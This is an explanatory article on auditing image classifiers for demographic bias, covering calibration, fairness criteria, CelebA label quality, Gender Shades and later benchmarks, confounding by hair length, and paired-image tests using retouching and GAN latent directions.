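# Auditing image classifiers by varying attributes and reading their scores

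## Scores, attributes and groups

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a numerical score for each label on a fixed list, such as "smiling", "wearing a hat" or "blurry". Photo services use classifiers to tag pictures and pick out good shots, while police forces, border agencies and employers use related programs to analyse faces. An audit checks whether a classifier treats some people worse than others, and outside auditors often have only the scores to work with.

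A smile detector is a convenient example because few people object to the task. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained one at Google on photographs of celebrities and then audited it in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. Their network is old, but classifiers still reach their decisions by the same steps.

### From picture to decision

The detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that starts from the colour values of the pixels and ends in a single raw number. Researchers call this number the logit and write it $z$. It can take any value, positive or negative, and a larger value counts in favour of "smiling". A classifier for a yes/no label usually passes the logit through the sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

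$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The result $s$ is the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens at the ends, so the same change in the logit changes the score more for a borderline face than for an obvious grin. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the score, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

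To turn a score $s$ into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold $t$. The system treats the label as present when $s \ge t$, and Denton and colleagues used $t = 0.5$. At that threshold, faces scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same decision, while a face scoring 0.49 gets the opposite one. A higher threshold labels fewer unsmiling faces as smiling but misses more real smiles. Two companies using the same network with different thresholds can therefore make different mistakes.

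### Why 0.8 need not mean 80 percent

It is tempting to read a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that the person is smiling. That reading is right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that of all the images with a score of 0.8, 80 percent really do have the label. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ when the label is present and $S$ for the score:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

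The sigmoid doesn't guarantee this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same set of pictures. The small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to training, which minimises a penalty that keeps shrinking as correct answers become more confident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by inflating its scores.

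To measure the problem, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. Averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size, gives the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $n$ the number of images.

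Image classifiers used to be generally overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer models tend to be underconfident on pictures like those they trained on. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2 percent against 81.8 percent) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Some classifiers are still overconfident. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a yes/no classifier that separated vehicles from animals gave scores too close to 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single classifier can also be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

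The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$, chosen on labelled images held out from training. This cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. It can also worsen calibration when the images change. Hekler and colleagues found that it did so for another model, EVA, on badly corrupted images.

Temperature scaling divides each logit by $T$, which changes the distances between scores. With $T = 2$, a face that scored 0.88 now scores 0.73. The sign of a logit never changes, so with a threshold of 0.5 every yes/no decision stays the same. An audit finding such as "makeup raises the score by 0.05" therefore depends partly on the choice of $T$, even though that choice doesn't affect any decision.

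It is also unclear what the 80 percent would be a percentage of, because people disagree about half-smiles. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which one cluster of examples would split annotators 70 to 30, so that a majority vote always picked the same answer. Temperature scaling against the majority labels reduced the calibration error on those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but raised the error measured against individual annotators' judgments from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. A score can therefore look well calibrated against majority labels and still overstate how much people agree.

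### Label, attribute, group

The label is what the classifier predicts, here "smiling". The attribute is what the auditor sorts by or changes, here heavy makeup. The group is the people whose treatment is in question, here women or men as recorded in the data.

Labels, attributes and groups are easy to confuse because each is a column of ones and zeros in the data, and the same column can have different roles in different studies. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) uses "attractive" as the label and makeup as one of the attributes that contribute to it. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another common set-up, in which "blond hair" is the label and "male" defines the groups.

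Makeup is also a likely confounder in comparisons of women with men in the photographs, since Park and He report a correlation of −0.667 between "heavy makeup" and "male". The two attributes still differ, because many of the women wear no heavy makeup. Denton and colleagues edited makeup, beards and apparent age but refused to edit "male", arguing that this would only alter features that viewers commonly read as signs of gender.

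### Error rates and two definitions of fairness

Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ when the detector outputs "smiling" and $Y = 1$ when the annotators recorded a smile. The false-positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector marks as smiling, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0)$. The false-negative rate is the share of smiles that it misses, $P(\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1)$. The true-positive rate is the share it catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. Denton and colleagues reported these figures for their detector:

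| Photographs | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.3% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Women ("male" = no) | 90.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Men ("male" = yes) | 88.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Heavy makeup | 90.2% | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 88.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |

The detector misses men's smiles more than twice as often as women's, and it wrongly detects smiles more often in women than in men. An audit that compared only accuracy would miss these differences, because accuracy for women and men differs by less than two points. The makeup rows have the same pattern. The table alone doesn't show whether makeup, sex or something else in the pictures is responsible.

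Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a criterion. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group. For two groups, $A = 0$ and $A = 1$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

The smile detector does not satisfy equalized odds. It detects 95.0 percent of women's smiles and 88.8 percent of men's, and it wrongly labels 16.5 percent of unsmiling women and 11.9 percent of unsmiling men as smiling. The criterion also applies directly to scores. If smiling women and smiling men have the same distribution of scores, and unsmiling women and unsmiling men do too, then equalized odds holds at any shared threshold.

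An auditor can check the criterion with three columns of data (label, group and decision), without access to the network or the pictures. But the criterion assumes that the recorded labels are correct, so a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would always pass, even if they reflected the annotators' prejudices.

Counterfactual fairness is about individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

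$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

This must hold for every outcome $y$ and every alternative group $a'$. Here $a$ is the person's actual group and $x$ stands for the person's other observed features. The subscript in $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ means that the group is set to $a'$ and the consequences follow. To calculate this, we infer the likely unobserved background facts from what is observed, switch the group, and then work out what the person's other features, and so the prediction, would have been.

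The phrase "let the consequences follow" is an important part of this definition. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Suppose people of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, yet its price is unfair by this definition, because changing the driver's race would change the colour of the car and therefore the price. In the smile example, imagining a woman as a man means changing whatever follows from sex, which could include makeup and hair. Removing the makeup from her photograph is a much narrower test. The full test needs a causal model of how sex affects a person's appearance. Denton and colleagues had no such model, and they warned readers not to treat their image generator as one.

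Feature importance measures how much a classifier's output depends on one feature, but its meaning varies greatly with the definition of "depends." Denton and colleagues changed the makeup in a face and recorded how far the score moved. Park and He instead fitted a statistical model to the table of attributes, divided each prediction among the columns, and interpreted the resulting rankings as associations, not causes. Makeup could be high on one measure and low on the other even if both were calculated correctly.

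### Two questions for one detector

An auditor can check whether the smile detector's scores or errors differ between women and men, and whether changing only the makeup on a given face changes its score.

The answers can differ because the first question compares different people. Women and men in a photo collection may also differ in age, pose, lighting and how carefully their photos were labeled, so a detector that ignores makeup can still miss more of men's smiles. A detector can also be very sensitive to makeup and show no gap between the groups, if some other difference between them cancels the effect.

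### CelebA and its labels

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities that Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). Each photograph has 40 yes/no labels, from "eyeglasses" to "attractive". CelebA suits fairness research because one table supplies the label, the attribute and the group. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists well over a dozen fairness studies that use it, and Park and He were still auditing it in May 2026.

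Liu and colleagues wrote only that a professional labelling company had supplied the labels, and published no definitions or estimate of accuracy. Yes/no labels are crude for most of the attributes, since hair can be more or less wavy and makeup more or less heavy, and the cut-off depends on the annotator. Researchers also disagree about which labels are subjective. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes "smiling" as objective and "heavy makeup" as subjective, whereas *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) classes "smiling" as subjective.

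*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) measured the disagreement by having two people label the same 1,000 faces independently. They differed on 3 faces for "eyeglasses" (the glasses were pushed up on the head), 23 for "male", 141 for "smiling" and 181 for "heavy makeup". For "high cheekbones" they differed on 512, so they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and compared the original labels within each pair. The labels differed in 12 pairs for "male", 196 for "smiling" and 249 for "heavy makeup". For "smiling", that is under 4 percent of pairs, compared with 14 percent of faces for the two new annotators. Perhaps the company used a stricter definition, or the same person labelled both copies.

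The steadiness of "male" should not be too reassuring. Park and He stress that the column records how somebody classified a face by its appearance, which does not establish biological sex or how the person identifies. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports wrong names and mislabelled ages and genders in CelebA, and judges many similar datasets unsuitable for evaluating bias.

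Some columns contain many outright errors, mostly in one of the two labels. In the sample that Wu and colleagues checked, 43 percent of the faces labeled "bald" were not bald, while almost none of the faces labeled "not bald" were bald. For "mouth slightly open", about 21 percent of the "no" labels were wrong and under 2 percent of the "yes" labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found that errors in the "mouth slightly open" column were correlated with "smiling", "blurry" and "high cheekbones", and that training on corrected labels improved a classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, by about 10 percent.

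The smile detector's false-negative rates for women and men differ by about six points, and some of that gap could come from annotators recording smiles less reliably for one sex than for the other. Wu and colleagues did not estimate the error rate for "smiling" because they checked only the attributes on which their two annotators had agreed at least 95 percent of the time.

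## Comparing groups in existing photographs

The smile detector's error rates for women and men came from an observational audit, which sorts existing photographs into groups by attribute and compares the classifier's scores or mistakes between the groups.

### From photographs to error rates

An auditor starts with photographs like those the classifier will be used on, each with its correct label. People or software then record attributes such as skin tone, sex and hair length. The auditor sorts the photographs into cells, each of which is a group, such as women, or an intersection of groups, such as dark-skinned women. Audits usually include intersections because the average error rate for all women can hide a much higher rate among some of them.

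Next the auditor runs the classifier on every photograph, with one threshold throughout. If cell $g$ has $n_g$ photographs and the classifier gets $k_g$ of them wrong, the cell's mean score and error rate are

$$\bar{s}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} s_i, \qquad \hat{e}_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

Two groups can have different mean scores but similar error rates. Suppose smiling women score 0.95 on average and smiling men 0.75, with nearly everyone above a threshold of 0.5. The detector then misses few smiles in either group, but if a company raised the threshold to 0.8, it would miss many of the men's. Mean scores are comparable only among photographs with the same correct answer, because if a larger share of the women in the collection are smiling, their mean score should be higher.

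Each cell is a sample, so its error rate is uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works when a cell has few errors or none:

$$\frac{\hat{e} + \frac{c^2}{2n} \pm c\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n} + \frac{c^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{c^2}{n}}, \qquad c = 1.96$$

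Ten errors in 100 photographs give an interval from 5.5 to 17.4 percent, and 100 errors in 1,000 give one from 8.3 to 12.0 percent. The auditor then compares cells by subtracting or dividing their error rates. Reporting both results is useful because a rise from 1 to 3 percent is a difference of only 2 percentage points but triples the error rate.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for labelling faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked the existing test sets and found them unsuitable. In one US government benchmark, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women.

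Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Annotators labelled each person's sex based on names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist assigned the final skin labels using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical scale of how skin reacts to sun. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", so that an error of one step would rarely change a person's group.

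They ran the three programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (approx.) | 1,270 | 271 | 318 | 296 | 385 |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

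The Face++ row shows why intersections matter. Skin type made almost no difference among men but a 28.5-point difference among women.

The paper's error rates seem to be the share of each group that got the wrong label. The paper, however, defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that were wrong. In the South African portraits, for example, Microsoft's program misclassified no men, so every "female" label was correct, yet the reported error rate for darker-skinned women is 23.8 percent.

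Only IBM's program returned a confidence score. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and Face++'s programs returned only a label, so outsiders couldn't work out how a different threshold would have changed the results.

Image quality could also have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose. All three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 23.8 to 36.0 percent, and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned women. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with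 face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. A later experiment with synthetic faces cast doubt on the role of skin tone.

The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication. IBM released a new version within 66 days and the other two within about 190. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that naming the companies publicly drove the improvement, although there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos to show whether they had also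 improved.

### FACET and FHIBE

Parliamentary portraits are an easy case, with frontal faces and good light. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark from Meta that covers 50,000 people in 32,000 images of everyday scenes. Annotators assigned people to 52 categories, such as nurse or guitarist, and recorded 13 attributes, including hair type and lighting. For skin tone they used the ten-shade Monk scale, because Gustafson and colleagues consider the Fitzpatrick scale unreliable for photographs and too coarse for dark skin. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, and each annotator could choose several shades.

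One test measured how well an object detector drew boxes around people. Under a strict standard for a correct box, the detector found 85.0 percent of people with the lightest skin tone and 80.4 percent of those with the darkest. The gap varied with hair type. Among bald people, the detector found 87.8 percent of those with lighter skin and 77.5 percent of those with darker skin. Among people with straight hair, it found 84.8 and 85.6 percent, respectively.

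FACET's labels record how strangers perceived the people in the pictures. For the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025, Sony AI instead paid people to submit photographs and describe themselves. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who reported their own age, ancestry, pronouns, skin tone and hairstyle. Annotators added only what needs an outside view, such as head pose and body outline. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, explains that the team chose pronouns over sex or gender identity because people more often share their pronouns publicly.

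Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form and can withdraw later. When someone does, Sony issues a new version of the dataset without that person's images and tells users to delete the old one. Two audits a year apart may therefore use slightly different photographs.

The models that Sony AI tested did worse on older people, as Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* reports. Vision-language models tended to associate long hair with "she/her" and short hair with "he/him". Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) adds that some models misgendered people with unconventional hairstyles, and that some linked African ancestry with rural surroundings. An auditor whose photographs were labelled only with sex and skin tone could not have traced an error to hairstyle.

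Sony AI aimed for even numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry in FHIBE but ended up with too few older people, the group on which models did worse. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. The main subjects appear in about six photographs each. A classifier that fails on one photograph of a person will often fail on the next, so a confidence interval calculated as if each photograph showed a different person is too narrow. The terms of use forbid using the dataset to test tools for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which probably rules out using it to repeat the Gender Shades study.

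### Hair length as a confounder

Differences in hair length can create a gap in error rates between skin tones even when skin tone has no effect. Suppose a classifier errs on 20 percent of short-haired women and 5 percent of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80 of 100 dark-skinned women have short hair, but only 10 of 100 light-skinned women do, the expected error rate is 17 percent for the dark-skinned women and 6.5 percent for the light-skinned women.

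| | Short hair | Long hair | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dark-skinned women | 80 women, 16 errors | 20 women, 1 error | 17% |
| 100 light-skinned women | 10 women, 2 errors | 90 women, 4.5 errors | 6.5% |

The 10.5-point gap between the two groups' error rates, 17% and 6.5%, comes entirely from hair length. The share of women with short hair differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, and short hair adds 15 points to the error rate, so hair length accounts for 0.70 × 15 = 10.5 points. An auditor who had labelled only skin tone would report that the classifier fails on dark-skinned women more than two and a half times as often as on light-skinned women.

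If the auditor has also labelled hair length, they can easily expose the confounder by comparing women with similar hair lengths. In both groups, the error rate is 20 percent for short-haired women and 5 percent for long-haired women. The auditor can also reweight the photographs so that both groups have the same mix of hair lengths. If 45 percent of each reweighted group has short hair, both groups have an error rate of 11.75 percent.

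In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend weighted comparisons like this alongside the ordinary ones. They prove that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently in groups whose features or outcomes are distributed differently. A model can therefore have unequal error rates even when no better model was available, and equal error rates don't prove that it is fair.

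Face recognition programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, are a real case similar to the invented example. They are usually less accurate for women than for men. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023) found that the gap largely disappears when the test images of women and men are balanced on hairstyle.

The error rates of 17 and 6.5 percent are still correct, though. If dark-skinned women like those in the test use the product, it will make 17 errors per 100 photographs of them, and the nuisance or harm to them is the same whether hair or skin is responsible. An observational audit establishes that disparity for people and photographs like those in the test set. The cause matters when someone tries to fix the disparity, because here more training pictures of short-haired women would probably help, while more pictures of long-haired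 dark-skinned women probably would not.

How far the result extends beyond the test set depends on how the people in it were selected. Members of parliament are not a random sample of their countries' populations, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has skewed the data, both plain and weighted comparisons can mislead unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about the selection process.

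### Why auditors can't control for everything

Balancing on hair length removes one confounder, but *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, by Meister, Zhao and colleagues, shows how many other attributes would also need balancing. They trained models to predict whether a picture's label was "female" or "male" in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. One model received only three numbers per picture, the average amounts of red, green and blue. Given one picture with each label, it would rank the pair correctly 58.0 percent of the time on COCO and 59.1 percent on OpenImages, against 50 percent for guessing. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up.

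A neural network still reached 70.8 percent on COCO from the background when a rectangle hid the whole person. Women also fill more of the picture than men, on average 18 percent compared with 13 percent. Meister and colleagues conclude that it is "futile to control for all possible differences". They don't show that any of these differences changes a particular classifier's error rate. Differences that don't affect errors don't harm an audit, but an auditor can't know in advance which ones those are.

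Comparing groups on many attributes at once also requires many photographs. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so the 1,270 portraits in Gender Shades would average little more than one per combination.

Adjusting for some attributes removes part of the difference the auditor wanted to measure. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings expose lighter skin better than darker skin. An auditor who compared only well-exposed photographs might find no gap in error rates, even if dark-skinned customers still got more errors because their photographs were badly exposed. A sensible auditor picks a few attributes to adjust for beforehand, gives a reason for each, and publishes the unadjusted rates next to the adjusted ones.

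### Small cells and many comparisons

Even when photographs are divided by only two attributes, some groups can be too small to give precise error rates. The South African portraits in Gender Shades include only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a classifier that makes no errors on 27 people could still have a true error rate of up to 12 percent. Microsoft's error rate of 23.8 percent on about 154 darker-skinned women has an interval of roughly 18 to 31 percent, so the gap between the two groups is larger than the uncertainty, but smaller differences in the same data would not be. IBM's 1.6 percent error rate for lighter-skinned men in these portraits comes from one misclassified man.

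FACET has 25 times as many images but still has this problem. Its annotators perceived only 95 people as outside the gender binary, an average of fewer than two for each of its 52 categories. An auditor can report a rough overall figure for this group but can say almost nothing about smaller subgroups, such as non-binary nurses.

More cells also mean more chances of a false alarm. Gustafson and colleagues compared how often CLIP, a vision-language model, recognised each category in people perceived as women and as men, and they list the largest gaps. CLIP did better on women by 21.7 points for "dancer" and 12.9 for "nurse", and better on men by 16.4 points for "gardener". Suppose there were no real gaps at all, and an auditor tested 52 categories separately at the usual 5 percent level. The auditor would expect 2.6 false alarms, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one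 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so the gap in each category has to be significant at about the 0.1 percent level. This makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real gaps in small categories easier to miss. Even with the correction, the largest gap in a long list is usually an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest. Measuring that gap again on fresh photographs gives a less biased estimate.

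### When software assigns the labels

Larger cells need more labels, and hand-labelling is expensive, so many auditors let a second classifier estimate age, sex or skin type. Its mistakes then enter the audit. Take the hair example again, with equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned women, and suppose the software gives 20 percent of each group the wrong skin tone at random. The "dark-skinned" cell now has an error rate of 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 14.9 percent and the "light-skinned" cell one of 8.6 percent. The gap has shrunk from 10.5 points to 6.3. If a share $m$ of each equal-sized group is mislabelled at random, then

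$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - 2m) \times \text{true gap}$$

An auditor who knows $m$ can divide by $1 - 2m$ to recover the true gap, though the uncertainty grows by the same factor.

An $m$ of 20 percent is not far-fetched. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, trained software to sort faces into five skin types. It was right for 76 percent of synthetic faces and at most 65 percent of CelebA faces. (They chose the Fitzpatrick scale that Gustafson and colleagues had rejected, arguing that the Monk scale's many shades make groups hard to separate.)

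They audited the make-up of face collections, for instance whether women and men in CelebA have the same mix of ages and skin types. Such checks can reveal confounders in classifier audits. In CelebA, 73 percent of the women but 36 percent of the men appeared to be in their twenties, so any comparison of the sexes there also partly compares ages.

To allow for labelling errors, Lafargue and colleagues first measure the labelling software's error rate on hand-labelled faces. They then randomly change the automatic labels at that rate, rerun the statistical test, and repeat this many times. They base their verdict on the median p-value. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were alike. The correction changed 88 of 126 results on whether women and men had the same mix, and 84 of those 88 became more lenient.

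That many reversals show how much a verdict can depend on trusting the software, but not that the lenient verdicts are right. Random mislabelling already blurs real differences, and further shuffling blurs them more. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their method accepts "no difference" too readily, and say they prefer this to discouraging users with false alarms. An auditor looking for discrimination might well prefer false alarms to missing a real difference.

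Random shuffling also can't simulate labelling errors that follow a pattern. If the labelling software mislabels badly lit faces as dark-skinned, and the classifier under audit also makes more errors in bad light, the audit will find a skin-tone gap that doesn't exist. An auditor can check for this by hand-labelling a random sample and seeing whether the two programs fail on the same photographs.

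## Making images that differ in one attribute

Balancing existing photographs removes only the confounders that an auditor has labelled. In a paired-image audit, the auditor instead makes two images of the same face that differ in one attribute, such as makeup, runs the classifier on both and compares the scores. If nothing else differs, makeup must have caused any change in the score.

That condition is hard to meet. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), an audit of programs that rate images, acknowledges that its own matched pictures do not meet it and that perfectly controlled pairs of people from different demographic groups do not exist. Auditors have four main ways to approximate it.

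### Retouching real photographs

The simplest way is to recolour the pixels of a real photograph. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues did this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) to test whether skin tone itself caused the errors reported in Gender Shades. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and ran IBM's gender classifier on them. It correctly classified 82.5 percent of the dark-skinned women and 98.5 percent of the light-skinned women.

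Muthukumar and colleagues first separated each pixel's brightness from its colour. In these portraits, light and dark skin had nearly the same colour values and differed almost entirely in brightness. A program can therefore change skin tone by adjusting brightness. It finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels, adds the difference between that and the desired brightness, and limits the new values to the range from 0 to 255. The edit takes milliseconds, but the resulting images can look unnatural.

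A slower method, optimal transport, changes the original picture as little as possible while giving its skin pixels the same spread of brightness as a chosen target. The results look more realistic, but each image took 30 seconds to a minute, so the team used only ten targets.

The classifier returned a score for "male". These are the 95 percent confidence intervals for the average change in that score:

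| Edit | Brightness shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women, lightened | −0.013 to 0.015 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Light-skinned women, darkened | −0.010 to 0.001 | −0.035 to 0.016 |

Only one interval excludes zero, and that change is small. Lightening the skin corrected the labels of 5 of the 212 dark-skinned women with the first method and 9 with the second, a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points against a gap of 16. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone alone had little effect on this classifier. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes the conclusion more convincing.

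Retouching works for skin tone because a simple rule about brightness captures most of it. No such rule can lengthen someone's hair, since the editor would have to invent the missing pixels. Hair length might have explained some of the errors, because 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women whom IBM's classifier got wrong had short hair. The researchers therefore cropped the hair out of the portraits. IBM's service didn't let them restrict it to such crops, so they trained other classifiers on them, and the gap in accuracy between dark- and light-skinned women remained. A classifier can evidently have this gap without any information about hair, but the test didn't establish whether IBM's service relied on hair.

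### Latent directions

For attributes like hair, age and makeup, auditors turned to image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Once trained, the generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, the latent code $\mathbf{w}$, into a face. Denton and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers for their audit of the smile detector. Similar codes give similar faces, so a small change to the code in the right direction should add makeup and leave the person recognisable.

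To find that direction, Denton and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They generated faces from random codes and trained an encoder, a network that recovers the code from the image.
2. They encoded 800 CelebA photographs with the label "heavy makeup" and 800 without it.
3. They fitted a linear classifier to the codes. It computes $\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{w} + b$, which is positive on the makeup side and negative on the other. The boundary between the sides is flat.
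4. They took the normal $\mathbf{n}$, the vector at right angles to the boundary, and scaled it to length 1. This is the makeup direction.
5. They generated a face from a random code, $G(\mathbf{w})$, and an edited version, $G(\mathbf{w} + \lambda\mathbf{n})$. A positive $\lambda$ adds makeup and a negative one removes it.

Because $\mathbf{n}$ has length 1, moving by $\lambda\mathbf{n}$ raises the linear classifier's output by $\lambda$. No other move of the same length raises it as much.

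Both images in such a pair come from the generator, so the classifier can't treat one differently because it is a real photograph. But this limits the audit to faces the generator can make. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that their generator, StyleGAN2, produced mostly white-looking faces unless they steered it toward others.

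They also did not use the encoder. They generated 5,000 faces, asked people to rate each one, and fitted linear models to the codes and ratings. Software would have labelled the faces faster, but its biases would have affected the directions.

### Making directions orthogonal

Directions found in this way usually overlap. When Balakrishnan and colleagues shortened a face's hair, the face also came to look more masculine.

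The geometry explains why. Let $\mathbf{n}_h$ be the direction of longer hair and $\mathbf{n}_g$ the direction of a more feminine face, both of length 1. Let $\rho = \mathbf{n}_h \cdot \mathbf{n}_g$, the cosine of the angle between them. Women in photographs tend to have longer hair than men, so $\rho$ is positive. Moving the code by $\lambda\mathbf{n}_h$ changes the two attribute values by

$$\Delta_{\text{hair}} = \lambda, \qquad \Delta_{\text{gender}} = \lambda\,(\mathbf{n}_h \cdot \mathbf{n}_g) = \lambda\rho$$

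If $\rho = 0.6$, lengthening the hair by one unit also makes the face 0.6 units more feminine. The remedy is to subtract from the hair direction the part that lies along the gender direction:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{n}_h - \rho\,\mathbf{n}_g$$

The new direction is orthogonal to $\mathbf{n}_g$, meaning at right angles to it, because

$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{n}_g = \rho - \rho = 0$$

Moving along $\mathbf{v}$ therefore leaves the gender value where it was. It still lengthens the hair, though more slowly, since $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{n}_h = 1 - \rho^2$. To lengthen the hair by $\lambda$, the auditor has to move the code by

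$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho^2}\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \text{a distance of } \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The distance is 1.25 times as long as before when $\rho = 0.6$, which is not a serious problem, but 3.2 times as long when $\rho = 0.95$. A move that long may end at a code far from those the generator was trained on, where the faces start to become distorted.

With more than two attributes, the auditor removes from each direction any part that lies along the others. When Balakrishnan and colleagues did this, shortening the hair no longer made faces look more masculine. Changes in skin tone looked much the same as before because the skin tone direction was already nearly orthogonal to the others.

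Moving along an orthogonal direction keeps only the linear model's estimate of gender constant. If the true relation between codes and faces is curved, a face can become more feminine while the estimate stays the same. An attribute that nobody has rated has no direction to subtract, so it can change freely.

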